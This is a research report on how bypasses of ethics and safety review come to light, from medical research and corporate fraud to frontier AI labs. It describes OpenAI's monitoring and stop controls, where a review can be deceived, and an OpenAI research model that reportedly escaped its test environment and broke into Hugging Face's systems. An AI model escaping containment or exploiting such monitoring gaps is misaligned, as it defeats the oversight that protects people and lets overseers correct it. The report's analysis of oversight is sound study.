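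Tsan and Puglisi acknowledge the objection that unreviewed research may leave no records to audit. They reply that such work would be hard to hide because everyone now knows that approval is necessary, and that unauthorised research "will eventually come to light". Their example, William Halford's herpes vaccine, is not very reassuring, since his hotel injections stayed hidden from the public for about four years. Undetected experiments also can't be counted, so the known cases are little guide to how many remain hidden.

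Problems can also surface outside audits and inspections. At a VA hospital in San Diego, doctors took liver tissue from seriously ill veterans in a hepatitis study without their prior informed consent. Whistleblowers disclosed this to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, according to the agency's *VA Physicians Harvested Liver Tissue from Sick Patients for Research* (2021).

The other case, in Arkansas, looks like an honest mistake. A university's ethics committee had approved a study of heart damage from chemotherapy, but the researchers analysed some of the samples at a VA hospital. The samples could still be traced to patients, so the hospital's committee should also have approved the work. The researchers said they had not known this, and the hospital agreed that their training had been inadequate, according to PLOS ONE's *Retraction* (2019). An audit of the VA's list might well have missed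 the study, because its approved protocol was at the university.

Tsan and Puglisi suggest adding periodic checks that studies marked as exempt really are exempt. These could catch mislabelled work, since a request for an exemption leaves a record. To find work that nobody submitted, an auditor would have to start with something else that the research produces or uses up, as Jenson did with the abstracts.

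### How often do federal inspectors look?

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) made a routine visit to Harvard Medical School in March 2004. Reviewers randomly chose 25 of about 400 studies the school had conducted over four years and asked for closer scrutiny of eight, according to Neyfakh's *Officials Find Ethical Lapses in HMS Labs*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper.

The most serious problem was an anonymous survey about gambling that a researcher had run without approval. He said he had not realised that anonymous research needed review. This is believable because many anonymous surveys are exempt. Neyfakh adds that nobody had told OHRP about the incident, so the school may already have known. Three other studies had consent forms that were too technical. A school spokesman denied that the review had identified any ethical lapses.

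None of this was scandalous, but the inspectors read only 25 of the 400 studies. Either they were lucky to come across an unapproved one, or there were others among the 375 they did not read.

Such visits have become very rare. OHRP's *DCO Activity Data* shows that in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 the office received 47 complaints and had three active cases. All three began with an allegation or some other sign of a violation, and no routine evaluations were under way. The office had 13 active cases at the end of fiscal 2023, three of them routine, and 17 cases of both kinds combined in early fiscal 2019.

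The complaint figures are harder to compare over time because OHRP stopped counting complaints that had nothing to do with research on people. That was the main reason the total fell from 782 in fiscal 2021 to 71 the following year. In fiscal 2025 the office counted 128 complaints and received 967 incident reports from institutions, which must report serious or continuing violations, suspended approvals and unexpected harm to participants.

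The decline in formal evaluations began earlier. HHS OIG's *OHRP Generally Conducted Its Compliance Activities Independently*, a review by the health department's inspector general, found that the office opened fewer of them from 2010 to 2015 and handled more allegations in other ways. OHRP does not usually publish those other responses, so three active cases do not mean that it ignored everyone else who complained.

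Complaints and incident reports both depend on someone noticing a problem and choosing to tell the government. Routine visits are OHRP's main way of finding problems that nobody has reported. OHRP chooses which institutions to visit partly by checking whether they have reported unusually few incidents. That is a good criterion as long as the visits actually happen, because a hospital that reports no incidents may be well run or may not be looking for them.

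### Violations that never reach the published papers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects much more often, visiting several hundred clinical research sites a year. It had no record of Halford's trial because he never applied for permission to test his vaccine.

In *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015), Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, examined what happened after inspectors found serious problems. He identified 57 published trials that had received the FDA's most severe rating in inspections between 1998 and 2013, according to HealthDay's *Research Misconduct ID'd by FDA Often Unreported in Literature* (2015).

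Inspectors had found false information in 22 of the 57 trials and departures from the protocol in 42. They had also found failures to protect patients or problems with oversight or consent in 30 trials, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Study finds lax clinical practices uncovered by FDA not reflected in peer-reviewed* (2015). Many trials had several of these problems. These figures can't be generalized to all drug trials, because Seife selected those with the worst ratings. The oversight category is also too broad to show how many trials lacked ethics approval.

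The government had already confirmed violations in these trials, but only three of the 78 resulting journal articles mentioned them. A doctor who read one of the other 75 would not have known about the violations. By contrast, critics of the Marseille institute's papers could cite what French inspectors found there.

The FDA had no systematic way of telling journals or other scientists about its findings, and it blacked out parts of the inspection documents before releasing them. Seife wrote in Slate (2015) that he and his students worked out some of the missing names by comparing the documents with databases of clinical trials. They could not identify the company or the study in about 500 other cases.

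## Which detection route has caught the most violators?

Whistleblowers have probably caught the most violators, judging by science fraud in general. Nobody seems to have counted how many evasions of research review each route has caught, so the evidence has to come from related kinds of misconduct and a few well-documented cases.

### Forty science frauds

Stroebe, Postmes and Spears (2012) come closest to a count in *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science*. The fraud of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, had just embarrassed their field, and they wanted to know how other frauds had been discovered before anyone based reforms on his.

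The paper's table lists 40 cases. Whistleblowers helped expose 21 of them, including two that were also detected by another route. Audits exposed about five, and outside readers or researchers exposed about five more. The paper's conclusion that most frauds come out through insiders is therefore correct, but by a narrow margin.

These are data frauds, and only some of them involved evading review. Stroebe and his co-authors call their cases a "convenience sample". They could use only frauds whose discovery was on public record, which leaves out cases that universities handled privately.

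Kennedy (2024), in *Addressing researcher fraud*, also names people close to the research as the most common source of first allegations, but he cites Stroebe's paper for this rather than a new count. He says more allegations now come from "data sleuths", outsiders who search published work for anomalies. Elisabeth Bik, who questioned the Marseille approvals, has done this full-time since 2019. In a similar count today, outsiders might well account for more than five cases in 40.

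### Ten cases side by side

The table below covers the main medical cases. The last column shows the time from the first known breach until someone raised the problem publicly or with a body that could act on it. Scott Reuben invented his trials, but the table includes him because missing approvals led to his exposure.

| Case | Type of evasion | Trigger | Confirmation | Years to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
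| He Jiankui (gene-edited babies) | Forged approval | Reporter reading a trial registry | Hospital, provincial investigators, court | 1.7 |
| Paolo Macchiarini (windpipe transplants) | Never submitted; a paper claimed approval | Four colleagues | Outside investigator, later the university | 3 |
| William Halford (herpes vaccine) | Never submitted | Tip to his university, source unknown | Reporters using participants' emails | 4 |
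| Joachim Boldt (intravenous fluids) | Never submitted; papers claimed approval | Readers who doubted his data | State medical association | About 10 |
| Yoshitaka Fujii (anaesthesia) | Eight papers without proper approval | Readers who doubted his data | His university | Unknown |
| Marseille institute (infectious disease) | One approval stretched over other studies | Critics reading its papers | Government inspectors, among others | Unknown |
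| Golden Rice study | Incomplete consent; no proof of approval in China | Campaign group reading the paper | Chinese authorities, Tufts University | Unknown |
| Scott Reuben (pain relief) | Invented trials with no approval | Routine audit | Hospital inquiry | About 12 |
| Werner Bezwoda (breast cancer) | Never submitted; papers claimed approval | Doubts about his results and a company's precautionary audit | The audit, then a university inquiry | Unknown |
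| San Diego veterans' hospital (hepatitis) | Tissue taken without prior consent | Whistleblowers | Federal inquiry | Unknown |

These ten cases agree only partly with Stroebe's table. Audits are a minor route in both, but colleagues triggered just two of the ten exposures, or three if an insider tipped off Halford's university, while people reading published papers triggered four. This difference is weak evidence because the cases were chosen to illustrate different routes, and another ten could easily produce a different ranking.

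The cases are better evidence of how detection proceeds. The people who raised suspicions could rarely prove that an approval was missing. In five of the ten cases (He, Macchiarini, Boldt, Reuben and Bezwoda), the evidence about approval came from an ethics committee's members or records. Peer reviewers had passed papers by Macchiarini, Boldt and Reuben. This may be because, as Stroebe and colleagues write in a passage Kennedy quotes, scientists don't expect their colleagues to falsify data and so don't look for signs of it when they read.

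Exposure was also slow. The five evasions with a known starting point lasted between 1.7 and 12 years.

### Fraud in companies

Companies have better numbers. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about people who defraud their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of them, internal audits 15%, management reviews 13% and external audits 2 or 3%. Tips have uncovered the most cases in all 14 editions since 1996.

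Tips' lead looks smaller if the routes are grouped differently. Only 55% of tips came from employees, so employees' tips account for roughly a quarter of all cases. Internal audit, management review, document checks and account reconciliation (comparing two sets of financial records) together account for about 38%. Some of these checks also caught fraud sooner. Frauds found through account reconciliation had typically lasted eight months, compared with twelve for those found through tips. That may be partly because reconciliation catches simpler frauds.

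In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied a different problem, companies misleading their investors. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to work out who first brought it to light. After setting aside the cases exposed by a company's own governance, they found that no single group dominated in exposing the rest.

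| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator | 7% |

When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24%. Reporters seem to go after the big cases, since exposing an obscure accounting problem doesn't help them get a better job.

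"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" credits whoever first triggered a fraud's exposure. For Enron, it credits the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, who is famous as the whistleblower. The paper acknowledges that an employee may have secretly tipped off some of those it credits, so the 17% share it attributes to employees could be too low.

The two studies probably differ so much because of who committed the fraud. A company losing money to a dishonest employee wants to hear about it, but an employee who reports fraud to the managers deceiving investors may achieve nothing. Evading research review can resemble either situation. Baystate had little to gain from protecting Reuben and followed up his missing approvals, whereas the Karolinska Institute at first cleared Macchiarini, its star recruit. When an institution benefits from unreviewed work,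 tips to management will probably detect less of it than ACFE's 43% suggests.

### How much goes undetected?

Neither study could count the frauds that nobody discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates them using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. When Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the books closely, as did reporters and short sellers. Nobody had expected this scrutiny, so it could not have deterred frauds that were already under way.

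Suppose the same share *F* of companies commits fraud regardless of auditor. Let *d* be the chance that a fraud is detected in normal times, and *D* the chance under this extra scrutiny. Observers will then see fraud in *F × d* of ordinary companies and *F × D* of former Andersen clients. Dividing the first figure by the second removes *F* and leaves *d/D*. Since *D* cannot exceed 1, the normal detection rate *d* cannot be higher than this ratio.

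The best estimate of the ratio was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), so at least two-thirds of corporate frauds probably go undetected in normal times. Depending on how fraud is defined, the estimate ranges from 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed to 0.52 for cases in which the SEC took formal action. It also depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, the real detection rate could be higher. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier research that found no such difference, and they checked this for their own sample.

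There is no equivalent estimate for research review. Something similar happens on a small scale when one discovery leads people to look harder at the same researchers. Doubts about a single paper by Boldt led to the discovery of 88 unapproved articles, and questions about a few approvals in Marseille led to a list of 853 papers. In both cases, the initial concerns covered only a tiny part of what was later found. These figures can't be generalized to other researchers, because the people investigated were already under suspicion.

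### Who is missing from the counts?

Judging by famous cases probably overstates how many violators whistleblowers and reporters catch. Four doctors fighting their own university make a good story, and reporters normally publish what they discover. But a hospital that finds an unapproved study in its own files can stop the work, notify the regulator and say nothing in public. Few outsiders could name any of the hundreds of incidents that American institutions reported to the federal research-protection office in fiscal 2025, or the four unapproved studies that auditors found at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Many were probably honest mistakes, but a deliberate evasion handled the same way would be just as obscure.

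The corporate figures have their own biases. ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024, if the investigation was complete and they were reasonably sure who did it. Large, solved cases may not be typical. Requiring examiners to be reasonably sure of the culprit may also favour tips, since someone who reports a fraud can often name who did it. An earlier edition, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), cautions that some of its results probably reflect which organisations hire fraud examiners.

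Evaders who get caught may also be unusually careless. Kennedy suspects that investigating after an allegation works reliably only against extensive, careless fraud. Boldt published about a hundred papers in a decade, and the Marseille institute printed the same approval number on hundreds of papers. A researcher who skips review once, for a small study, leaves much less to notice. None of the ten cases above involved disguising research as coursework or programme evaluation, yet most respondents in the Pakistani faculty survey admitted to disguising it as programme evaluation. Even if the true rate is far lower, it seems that this kind of evasion is common but almost never becomes a public case.

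A route's share can also change quickly when the rules change. Dyck and colleagues found that the proportion of corporate frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron scandal and a new auditing standard in 2002. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the law often entitles them to part of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. ACFE found in 2024 that organisations with hotlines were nearly twice as likely as those without to learn of a fraud from a tip.

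### Why the busiest route may not be the best one

Even a complete list of catches would not show which route works best, because some routes cover far more studies than others. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 studies, 20 have no valid approval. Colleagues could notice a problem in any study, and they report a quarter of the unapproved ones, which is five. Auditors recognise a missing approval every time, but they check only 5% of studies, as Baystate may have done, so on average they catch one.

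| | Colleagues | Audit of 50 studies | Audit of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved studies they could have caught | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Unapproved studies caught | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 25% | 100% | 100% |

If colleagues and auditors catch different studies, colleagues catch five of the six that are detected. A manager who saw only those counts might cut the audit budget, even though an audit is four times as likely as a colleague to catch an unapproved study it covers. Expanding the audit would catch the other 14 unapproved studies.

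Tips probably lead in companies partly because hotlines are more common than some other detection methods. Among the organisations in the 2026 data, 73% had hotlines and only 44% carried out surprise audits, according to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*. But about half of the organisations monitored their data proactively, and ACFE credits automated monitoring with only 2 or 3% of detections, so how common each method is can't explain the whole lead.

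The audit's perfect score in the example also assumes that the auditors' list includes all 20 unapproved studies. If researchers never submitted 15 of them and the auditors worked from the ethics committee's files, even a full audit would find at most five, the same number that colleagues reported.

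## How does safety review work inside frontier AI labs, and where does it depend on individual staff?

Frontier AI labs review a model when it becomes more capable or is about to reach more people. Each lab writes its own rules for these reviews, and its reviewers rely on what the staff who build the model tell them, much as an ethics committee relies on a researcher's protocol. OpenAI tightened its rules after one of its research models got out of a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

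### Three stages at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment (release). The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

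| Stage | What the model can reach | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet access | Isolation and constant monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and internal systems | Tests of whether the model behaves as intended and can be monitored; filters against misuse |
| Release | Customers and whatever they connect it to | More safety tests and a published summary of the results; outside testing for the most capable models |

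OpenAI regards moving a model from research to staff use as a major change in risk. A model that helps employees with their daily work can directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its other models.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration, so for now a reviewer may have to approve a training run based on a much weaker argument.

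Stricter rules apply once a model's abilities cross certain thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) bars the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that its Astra model might be Critical for hacking, and it began monitoring all of Astra's work with software tools (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). By September it had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

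Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, treats one round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or prompts may bring out more. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it couldn't rule that out. This is a good default for catching evasion as well as error, because it means that leaving out a test result makes approval harder to get.

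### Who writes the safety case, and who decides?

OpenAI's September guidelines would have several senior managers review each safety case, for example a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them could veto the training run. The leaders in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI had begun applying the guidelines and expected to revise them, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026).

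Giving several executives a veto is more useful against a reckless manager than against a false statement, because three executives who read the same misleading document may all approve it. Holding managers responsible for safety in their performance reviews could give them a reason to fix problems early, but also a reason to want fewer problems put in writing.

Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards for release decisions. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a safety committee of the board oversees the result. According to the November document, the advisory group *may* check decisions at each stage, so some decisions presumably never reach it.

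The board committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit mission, quotes this testimony and adds that the committee often asked for more information before a final review. However, the committee can ask only about gaps it notices.

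It is harder to say how independent the people preparing the evidence are. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety left. The *Financial Times* then reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The merger could improve the evidence, since researchers know their models best, but it also means that one executive oversees both the people who want a model finished and the people who might have to say it isn't safe.

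OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The company considers the original version, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to have a simpler Responsible Scaling Policy. It listed levels of capability and the protections each one required, and the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, describes this commitment and the substantially different version of the policy that replaced it in February 2026.

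Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, is built around Risk Reports and sets rules for what Anthropic may redact and how it chooses external reviewers. When Anthropic introduced these reports, it said it would publish one every three to six months. A fixed schedule gives some protection against staff who fail to ask for a review, because the next report is due anyway. But a model could be in use for months before a scheduled report covers it, whereas an ethics committee has to approve a study before it starts.

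An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work.

Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Its tests are meant to give warning before a model reaches one. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached such a level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covers large-scale use inside the company, so someone has to judge whether a project counts as large-scale.

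All three companies have planned tests at more than one stage. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, compared early versions of their policies and found that testing typically took place during training, before deployment and afterwards. The policies also set conditions for halting work if protections proved inadequate.

### What happens when a lab breaks its own rules?

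OpenAI's governance framework provides for continuing legal and compliance reviews and a full assessment at least once a year. If the assessment finds that the company has not followed the framework as the European Union's code of practice requires, OpenAI must write and carry out a plan to fix the problem. The framework lists employee reports as one way an incident may be discovered, but it sets no penalty for an employee who evades review.

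OpenAI investigates safeguard failures even when no one was harmed, and discloses them if it judges this possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. This procedure seems designed mainly for misbehaving models, and might not cover an employee who skipped a review if no safeguard failed.

Anthropic's 2025 policy let employees anonymously report possible noncompliance to its Responsible Scaling Officer, and a complaint about the officer could go to the board. Google DeepMind has been less specific about breaches by staff. METR found that all three early policies expressed an intention to explore ways of monitoring compliance, such as oversight by boards or third parties, which is not yet a procedure for handling a breach.

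Rules that change quickly also make it harder to tell a breach from a misunderstanding. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote to its oversight bodies that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said they had followed the company's norms and asked for clear procedures. They were mainly defending their contacts with people outside the company, not their conduct in a safety review. But an employee accused of skipping a review could make the same defence, and reviewers would need a dated copy of the rules to check it.

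### How does this compare with an ethics committee?

OpenAI writes its own rules for safety review, its own leaders make up the advisory group, and management can reject the group's advice. American ethics boards, by contrast, work under government rules, include at least one outsider, and cannot be overruled when they refuse a study.

OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet a California law and the European code, both of which cover the most serious risks from advanced models. But the framework applies to staff use only when the danger is that a model might get around human oversight. An employee who gave staff access to a model without review could therefore break OpenAI's own policy without breaking the framework it wrote for regulators.

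Outsiders can't easily see approvals in either field. Ethics committees rarely publish theirs, and critics of the Marseille institute obtained only about a third of the approvals they wanted, even under French public-records law. But the critics at least had approval numbers to ask about. Public-records laws don't generally give the public a right to a private company's internal files, and a reader who doubts an AI lab's review has no independent committee to contact.

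The labs publish safety results when they release a model, but these may not describe how the model ran inside the company. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters in September that published tests "maybe have not been representative" of where models had been used (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). In November, OpenAI began a pilot that places assessors from four outside organisations inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The assessors should be able to learn more about OpenAI's reviews than any reader of a published report.

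Medicine and AI probably differ most in publication. Most medical researchers want to publish, though nobody forces them to publish every study, and readers of published papers triggered four of the ten medical exposures compared earlier. An AI company can profit from a model it never releases. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies do so, the public might never see a safety summary for the models that most need review.

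Use of an unreleased model can leave public traces. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. Nothing suggests that anyone skipped a review, but a public result like this shows that the model existed and that staff were using it by a certain date. Someone with access to the company's approvals could check whether one covered that use, as Hal Jenson did when he checked Scott Reuben's abstracts against approvals.

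### Where a review depends on one person's honesty

A reviewer can be deceived at the five points listed below. These points are inferred from the labs' rules and the medical cases. None of the company documents above describes an employee lying to a safety reviewer.

| What reviewers need staff to do | Medical parallel | What would reveal a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Declare that the work needs review | William Halford never submitted his herpes vaccine experiments | Computing jobs with no matching review; engineers who run the computers |
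| Describe its scope | An investigator left out the parts he expected his board to object to | Logs of the tools and data the model used; employees who worked with it |
| Choose the evidence | Paolo Macchiarini's papers described healthier patients than the medical records did | The complete set of test results; the people who ran the tests |
| Report later changes | Marseille researchers cited old approvals for new studies | Dated versions of the model; the training team |
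| Justify an exception | An investigator collected research data as coursework, then asked to use it as existing data | The written exception beside what happened next; the person said to have granted it |

**Declaring the work.** OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning, and for evaluations involving tools, on models at least as capable as one called Sol. Someone has to judge whether a partly trained model is that capable, and could make an honest mistake. Until the summer of 2026, the company concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run that used tools, so an undeclared run might have escaped the automatic check too. OpenAI now monitors everything its frontier models generate in research, which should make undeclared runs easier to notice, provided the model is correctly classed as frontier.

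For a reviewer's purposes, a model with its safeguards switched off is a different system from the same model with them on. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged running models without some of their usual protections in tests that led to security incidents. Neither case involved a false description, but both show why an approval needs to state which safeguards will be running, and why a reviewer should compare that statement with the system's settings.

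**Choosing the evidence.** Selective evidence is probably the hardest of these problems to detect, because every result in the safety case may be genuine. An outsider would have to know which other tests the team had run. Honest tests can also mislead, so an unrepresentative test is weak evidence of dishonesty. In July 2026, OpenAI paused staff use of a new model after failures that its earlier tests had missed, and concluded that tests should resemble the long tasks people actually give a model. Leaving out a known bad result would be much harder to excuse, and the colleague who ran that test would know it was missing.

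A medical researcher normally needs approval for any change to a protocol. OpenAI updates a model's published safety report if further training materially changes the model's abilities or if new uses materially raise the risk. At least every six months, it also considers whether the reports on its most capable models need an update, which it can skip if their abilities have not materially changed or if a better model is due within a month. The people training the model are best placed to judge whether a change is material, but they may also be under time pressure.

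The September guidelines call for OpenAI to be able to trace everything a misaligned model was later used for, such as producing training data or grading other models. This is meant to help OpenAI clean up after a model that behaves badly, but the same records could show that staff had used a model approved for one purpose for several others. Critics found something similar in Marseille, where researchers had cited one approval for many unrelated studies.

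**Justifying an exception.** Some exceptions depend on a quick judgement. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Declaring a false alarm in effect allows the work to continue, and an engineer could do so carelessly when tired, or dishonestly to keep the work going. Alerting three teams is a sensible precaution because colleagues outside the project also see the alarm and can object to the explanation.

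OpenAI's central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts in the infrastructure that runs the model, so it no longer depends on individual researchers to include a stop function in their programs. It works even if a researcher leaves one out, by accident or on purpose. Someone still has to learn that the work should stop and give the order.

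## Which bypasses of AI companies' internal review are known, and what brought them to light?

The clearest known bypasses are a change that someone at xAI made to its chatbot's instructions in May 2025 and a test of GPT-4 that Microsoft ran in India in 2022. Users noticed the effects of the xAI change within hours. An employee mentioned the Microsoft test to an OpenAI director, but Microsoft took years to confirm it publicly. A few other incidents are known, but in most of them it is still unclear whether anyone broke a rule.

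### Two changes to Grok's instructions

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and Grok is its chatbot. Like other chatbots, Grok has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company writes and the model receives along with each user's question. Editing the prompt is much easier than retraining the model. One person can do it in minutes, and it can change the answers that every user gets.

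In February 2025, users of Musk's social network X noticed that Grok's prompt told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could see this because xAI let users read the prompt. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Nolan doesn't date the edit, so it is unclear how long it went unnoticed.

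This may not have been evasion. Babuschkin complained that the employee had not asked for confirmation, which could mean that the employee broke a rule or that xAI didn't have one yet. He also said the system was "working as it should". The open prompt let users catch the change, but only after it had affected the answers they received.

The second, more serious incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, when someone changed the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Newsday (2025) reported that Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, video games or the name of a streaming service. Musk has often made similar claims about South Africa, whose government strongly denies them.

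Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok with a photo from a dog show and got an answer about white genocide. A chatbot's answers normally vary, but Grok kept making almost identical points. Golbeck concluded that someone had written the response into its instructions and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended.

xAI fixed the problem the same day. Late on Thursday it said that an unauthorised change had broken its policies and that "our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", according to the statement reproduced by VentureBeat. If Golbeck is right about the mistake, clumsiness helped to expose the change. An instruction that affected only answers about South African politics might have lasted much longer.

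### Did xAI keep its promises?

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", and a team working around the clock to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts immediately. That Thursday, Newsday found instructions on GitHub, including one telling Grok to be "extremely skeptical". But Newsday and VentureBeat wrote their reports within a day or so of the statement, so they can't show whether xAI kept publishing every change. The other two promises concern xAI's internal procedures, which outsiders can't easily check. Even publishing the prompts gives only partial protection, because readers have to trust that Grok is running the same text.

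xAI's promise of extra checks to stop employees from skipping review also suggests how the May change was possible. The existing process probably depended on people choosing to follow it.

Some people doubted xAI's account, partly because the company did not name the person responsible, say exactly what they had changed or explain how they got past the review. It had also blamed an employee in February, and both edits fitted Musk's interests or opinions. Babuschkin said Musk was not involved in the February change. When a Rolling Stone writer asked Grok in May whether Musk was responsible, its reply was that this was doubtful, but a chatbot has no special information about who edited its prompt.

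None of these reports contains evidence that Musk ordered either change. xAI could have resolved some of the doubts by publishing the record of which account made the May edit and whether anyone approved it. Without that record, the public must rely on xAI's own statement of what its investigation found.

### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft tested it on users of its search engine, Bing, in India. Microsoft did this without approval from the joint safety board that it and OpenAI had set up to review models before release. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, and adds that OpenAI had advised against the test. Microsoft evidently had a working copy of the model, so it could start the test without the board's agreement.

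Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have come across the chatbot months before its strange behaviour made headlines in the United States, and Semafor reported that early testers had complained of problems. But these users could not have known that a safety review was missing.

OpenAI's directors learned of the breach in India from an employee. According to the *New Yorker*, as quoted in thezvi's commentary *OpenAI #16*, the employee took director Tasha McCauley aside as she left a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing the board. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

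It is less clear what Altman knew. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leadership was not told of the test at the time, which could explain his silence. But it also reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim unless the people who gave that advice did not tell him. Madhyamam gives no explanation from Altman.

Microsoft changed its account of whether it had tested GPT-4 in India. In 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020 "based on earlier models". That could be true even if it tested GPT-4 there later. A spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the *New York Times* that the India tests had not used GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that they had. Madhyamam, the only one of these accounts to date the confirmation, says it came after the *New Yorker* article.

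Microsoft may have valued live testing more than the review. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, as saying in February 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". That is a reasonable view of product testing, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft couldn't have waited for the board to approve a live test.

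### Were the approvals real?

Two other disputes concern what Altman told colleagues about the same joint board. In the winter of 2022, he told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. One of the directors, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, which draws on the *New Yorker* investigation, reports that Toner had asked for the documents.

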